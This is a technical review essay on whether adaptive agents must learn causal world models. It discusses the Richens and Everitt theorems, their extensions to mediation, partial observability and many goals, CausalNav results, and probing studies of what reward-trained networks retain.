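The graph can't explain even this small lead. CausalNav accepts advice only if it agrees with the action the policy already prefers. This makes the system safer, but the policy always took its preferred action in these tests, so the advice could never change what the agent did. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad attribute any difference in cart-pole to the controller, which averages three copies of the SOMBRL module. They did not include a competitor of the same size.

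The learned graph was moderately accurate. On average, it had 6.8 arrows, compared with 5 in the true graph. It included 70 percent of the true arrows, and 53 percent of its arrows were correct. Across the ten seeds, the graph's accuracy had no clear relationship with CausalNav's advantage over SOMBRL (r = −0.15, p = 0.67). Seeds with larger prediction errors tended to have a larger advantage (r = 0.71, p = 0.02).

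Zhang, Goel and Ahmad conclude that standard measures of a world model's quality don't predict whether it helps control. The warning is sensible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it, because the graph couldn't change any action and so its accuracy couldn't have improved the returns through planning.

On the pendulum, CausalNav did not use its causal model for any seed, because its design switches the model off whenever a task has more than two possible actions. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad credit the reliability check with detecting poor predictions, but the reported pendulum runs had no trained causal model to check. They chose the two-action limit after seeing only these two tasks. In earlier trials, forcing the planner to influence the pendulum policy more strongly had lowered the return by 54 points with normal physics and 34 with altered physics.

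## Must an agent that adapts to shifts have learned a causal model?

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent can't adapt to shifts without causal knowledge. If an agent chooses well after each of a large set of changes to its environment, an observer can work out an approximate causal model of that environment from its choices alone. This holds for every kind of agent, including a neural network trained without a graph. The CausalNav tests might suggest otherwise, since agents with more accurate graphs did no better than the rest, but the proof rules that out wherever its conditions are met.

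In this setting, the agent makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and some variables in the environment. Its regret δ is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for the same conditions. The changes are local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone, such as setting the temperature to zero, raising it by ten degrees, or swapping "on" and "off". The agent must also cope with mixtures, in which one of several interventions occurs at random.

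If the agent is optimal under all of these, its policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility, directly or indirectly. If its regret is small, they determine an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, someone with an accurate causal model who knows which intervention occurred can compute the best policy, and small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret.

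The proof assumes that no single policy is best in every environment, since such a policy would require no knowledge of the environment. It also excludes rare coincidences. For example, if one variable changes only the spread of another, and the utility depends only on the average, no decision will reveal the connection between them.

### How choices reveal a probability

Suppose the cart's motor is either healthy or worn, and an agent has to guess which without seeing the motor. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. After a cold night, the motor is worn with probability 0.7. An observer knows the reward rule but not this probability.

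The observer can make the night cold, after which the agent should guess "worn", or repair the motor, after which it should guess "healthy". The observer mixes these interventions, making the night cold with probability q and repairing the motor otherwise. The agent knows q but not which intervention happened. The motor is worn with probability 0.7q, so the best guess switches from "healthy" to "worn" when 0.7q = 0.5, at q = 5/7. The observer tries many values of q, sees the guess switch at 5/7, and divides 0.5 by 5/7 to get 0.7, the probability that the motor is worn when the night is made cold. These numbers follow an example in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025).

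For warm nights, the observer mixes in an intervention that breaks the motor. If the guess switches at q = 5/9, the motor is healthy after a warm night with probability 0.9 and worn with probability 0.1. Setting the temperature therefore changes the probability of wear, so the graph has an arrow from temperature to motor. In larger graphs the observer works backwards from the utility, one variable at a time.

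An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 can switch early or late. The two guesses differ in expected reward by |1.4q − 1|, so the switch can come anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75. The observer's estimate will then lie between 0.67 and 0.74. With a regret of at most 0.01, the estimate will lie between 0.693 and 0.707. If damp cold nights raised the probability of wear only from 0.70 to 0.72, the observer couldn't detect this with the agent that has the larger regret bound. The recovered graph can therefore lack weak arrows, although it contains no false ones.

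### When nobody announces the shift

The agent in these theorems receives a description of each intervention, including the value of q. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that a real agent has to detect changes through sensors that are themselves part of the environment. Richens and Everitt had already addressed this objection in 2024. They argued that adapting to a shift is easier when it is announced, so any knowledge an agent needs for announced shifts is also needed for unannounced ones.

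The reply is sound, but it covers only agents that achieve low regret, which is much harder when the shift isn't announced. Just after the cart's motor wears, no agent can know that it has. If two faults produce the same data but require different commands, no agent can do well under both. The theorem doesn't apply to agents in that position, and it gives no method for finding out what changed.

An agent could also achieve low regret by learning from scratch after every shift. Its final policies would determine the causal model, but much of the information in them would have come from the new environments. Richens and Everitt therefore focus on agents that adapt without retraining.

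"Robust" also has a stricter meaning here than in worst-case planning. A max-min agent will take a safe action that returns 80 when nothing goes wrong, even if another action would return 100. Richens and Everitt count that as a regret of 20 percent of the best return, and at that level an observer would learn little from the agent's choices.

The theorem implies that if the training data don't show which of two variables causes the other, and the best policy after some shift depends on the answer, no training method can guarantee low regret. A learner that has only the log of the human driver who always cancelled the slope has a similar problem.

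*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) extends the converse result to unknown shifts. The agent has a causal model and represents each possible shift as an intervention on it. It maintains a joint belief about the current state and the shift, much like the cart's belief about its motor. The paper proves that the value function keeps the mathematical form standard POMDP planners rely on. A causal model is therefore useful before the agent knows what has changed, as long as the true change is among those it considers.

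### When decisions affect the environment

Richens and Everitt's main theorems assume that the decision does not affect any variable that influences the utility. Guessing whether a motor is worn fits this assumption, because the guess doesn't wear the motor. Driving a cart violates it, because the actions change the cart's velocity and position, which determine the later rewards. Richens and Everitt name MDPs as an example of what the assumption excludes, so the theorems don't cover ordinary reinforcement learning.

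According to a footnote in the same paper, an MDP can be written as a single decision in which the agent chooses a whole policy at the start and the utility is the total discounted reward. The problem then has the right format but still doesn't satisfy the assumption, because the chosen policy affects the cart's positions and velocities, which determine the reward.

The assumption would hold if the graph left out the positions and velocities and kept only what the policy can't influence, such as the temperature, the motor gain and the gusts of wind. But the utility function would then have to specify how much reward every policy earns for every gain and every pattern of gusts, and the theorem assumes that the observer knows this function. The observer would therefore need the cart's equations of motion in advance, and could recover only how the outside factors affect one another, such as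 how cold weather affects the gain. So the footnote doesn't solve the problem of recovering the dynamics.

Richens and Everitt expected that a more general proof was possible. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives one that covers mediation, where actions affect the utility through the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan also apply the result to POMDPs. When there are several decisions, their algorithm can fix the policies for all but one decision and treat the others as part of the environment. Under some conditions, a single robust agent is enough to recover the whole causal model, which can then be used to compute the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

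The algorithm in the workshop version of May 2025 needs considerable prior knowledge. Ceriscioli and Mohan assume that the observer knows the utility function, all the variables, the arrows immediately around the decision, and the probabilities that govern whatever the action affects directly. For the cart, those probabilities correspond to the velocity equation, which a worn motor alters. The algorithm would take this equation as given and recover the others. An early short version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), covers only optimal policies and describes the extension to small regret as work in progress.

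### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem that does cover sequential control. The agent's goals change in this theorem, while the dynamics stay fixed. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action in another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has a maximum failure rate δ, which means that for every such goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability of some transition, an observer can estimate it from the agent's policy with an error of at most

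√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the bound is 0.1 when n = 51 and 0.01 when n = 5,001. If the agent is only sure to reach half the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.5), the bound for n = 51 rises to just 0.14.

The observer again looks for the point where the agent's choice switches. Suppose a full command sometimes makes the cart's wheels slip. The observer could offer the agent two goals, at most k slips in n attempts or more than k, and have it signal its choice with its first action. A competent agent switches goals when k passes the typical number of slips, which is about n times the probability of a slip.

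An agent whose goals concern only the next state doesn't need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind can have a policy that contains no information about the transition probabilities. For other agents, the guarantee is weak for rare events. With P = 0.01, n = 101 and a perfect agent, the error can be up to 0.014, so the recovered model might omit the event. Such an omission can matter, because in the earlier example with γ = 0.99, a 1 percent chance per step of leaving the rewarding state halved its value.

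The recovery can also work when the agent doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the formal bound useless. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

One acknowledged limitation of the earlier result was that the agent had to observe the whole state. In February 2026, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extended the result to partly observed and random settings, and showed that goals with only two alternatives are enough.

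Both versions recover a predictive model, which contains less information than a causal graph. Suppose the temperature of the cart's motor and the current through it always rise together within one time step. A transition table predicts both equally well whether the current heats the motor or the heat raises the current, and an agent can use the table to pursue any goal. But if an engineer cools the motor with a fan, the agent needs to know the causal direction to predict whether the current will fall. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

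Even when time order determines the causal directions, as in the cart's two equations, the transition table doesn't show which parts of the dynamics change together. Making the cart heavier changes both its gain and its drag factor, but nothing in the original cart's transitions shows that these two numbers are linked. The theorem also assumes that transition probabilities never change, so an agent can meet its conditions and still have an outdated model once the motor wears.

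### Is the model inside the network?

The Alignment Forum post also objects to the term "world model" because it suggests that the agent consults an internal model, whereas the theorems concern only behavior. The post compares them to theorems about rational choice, which derive a utility function from a person's consistent bets without showing that the person calculates with one.

The point is correct, and Richens and colleagues agree that their own theorem does not show that an agent uses its model to plan. In the motor example, an observer could work out the probability 0.7 from a lookup table with the best guess for every q just as well as from an agent that reasoned about cold weather. The observer can extract a causal model from the table even though the table contains no graph.

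Researchers have to examine a network itself to find out what it represents. In a 2022 experiment cited by Richens and Everitt, Li and coauthors trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered this internal representation, the predicted moves changed to match. This is good evidence that the network uses a representation of the board, but a board position isn't a causal graph.

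Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents*, looked for causal information in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model. They gave the model records of experiments and trained a simple classifier to answer questions about the mechanisms from the model's last layer. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 95.8 percent on new families of mechanisms, but only 58.3 percent when the delay between an action and its effect had changed. Guessing would give 50 percent. The layer evidently contained a lot of causal information, but not in a form that let the classifier handle the changed delay.

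### What training for reward leaves out

Zhang, Liu and colleagues mainly studied what an agent retains about the mechanisms of its environment, which they call causal retention. After training, they froze what the agent had learned and tested whether it encoded which variable each action directly affects, under what conditions, with what result and after what delay.

In simulated systems with noise and hidden conditions, an agent trained to maximize reward recovered few of the direct causal links between actions and their targets. Its F1 score, which is lowered by both missed and false links, was 0.326, where 1 is perfect. In a separate comparison, a world model predicted the next values with 90.5 percent accuracy but had an F1 score of 0.239. Causal Core, the method proposed in the paper, scored 0.793. It stores an effect only after comparing what happens with and without the action and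 checking for misleading sensors, delays and hidden conditions.

The reward learner that scored 0.326 was a simple baseline that stored the effects associated with high-return actions, and its design did little to make it record anything else. Its score therefore shouldn't be taken as a measurement of deep reinforcement learning in general. Another method, which received a list of the misleading sensors, scored 0.789, almost the same as Causal Core, although it wrongly reported more hidden conditions.

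The theory behind the experiment is more general. Suppose that in one world a button switches on a heater directly, and in another the button opens a valve, which switches on the heater. If the agent is rewarded only for heat, every policy earns the same in both worlds, so no amount of reward data can distinguish them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove that whatever a learner stores from such data, in one of the two worlds it must be wrong at least half the time about what the button directly affects.

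This doesn't contradict Richens and Everitt, who also require low regret after interventions. Suppose pressing the button carries a small penalty and someone jams the valve shut. The agent should keep pressing the button in the first world and stop in the second, so an agent that chooses correctly in both must have information that the original rewards don't provide. Richens and Everitt also note that an agent with an incentive to learn a causal model may be unable to learn one from its training data.

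### Should training impose a graph?

Richens and Everitt see their result as support for methods that learn causal representations. It supports acquiring causal information, but gives no reason to prefer storing it in an explicit graph. If a recurrent network without a graph achieves low regret under all the required shifts, its policies must already contain that information, by the theorem. If the network fails, the theorem doesn't show that a graph would help. Whether to impose one, as FANS-RL and COREP do, depends on how much it helps an agent learn from limited data, which only experiments can show.

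An explicit causal structure can speed up adaptation in simple cases. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compared two models of a cause and its effect, one following the causal direction and one reversing it. The causal model adapted much faster after an intervention on the cause.

Results for larger systems are more mixed. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared models with and without a graph on the same data. When the models could observe everything, the graph had no direct effect on their errors in new conditions. When they could observe only part of the environment, the correct mask kept errors from spreading and helped when the layout changed. But the paper found it practically impossible to learn reliable causal representations from raw, correlated sensor readings with a limited number of interventions.

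Knowing where a change occurred can be useful even if the world model has no graph. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a decoder on the internal state of TD-MPC2, a pretrained world model for simulated robots, to predict how a robot would respond to a command. The decoder predicted the direction of the response correctly 91.9 percent of the time. When they reversed one of the robot's motors, accuracy for that motor fell to 5.7 percent, as one would expect if the model's internal state still reflected the old direction.

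The experiment then compared two ways of correcting the predictions, using the same new data from five states per motor. Adjusting the predictions for all motors at once raised accuracy for the reversed motor to 69.4 percent, but the error for the unaffected motors rose from 0.673 to 1.460, on a scale where predicting no response gives an error of 1. Testing each motor separately and correcting only the one that seemed reversed raised accuracy to 94.8 percent and left the other predictions unchanged. This method found the right motor in all nine runs, but it only had to decide whether each motor was normal or reversed. The experiment did not test whether the robots moved better.
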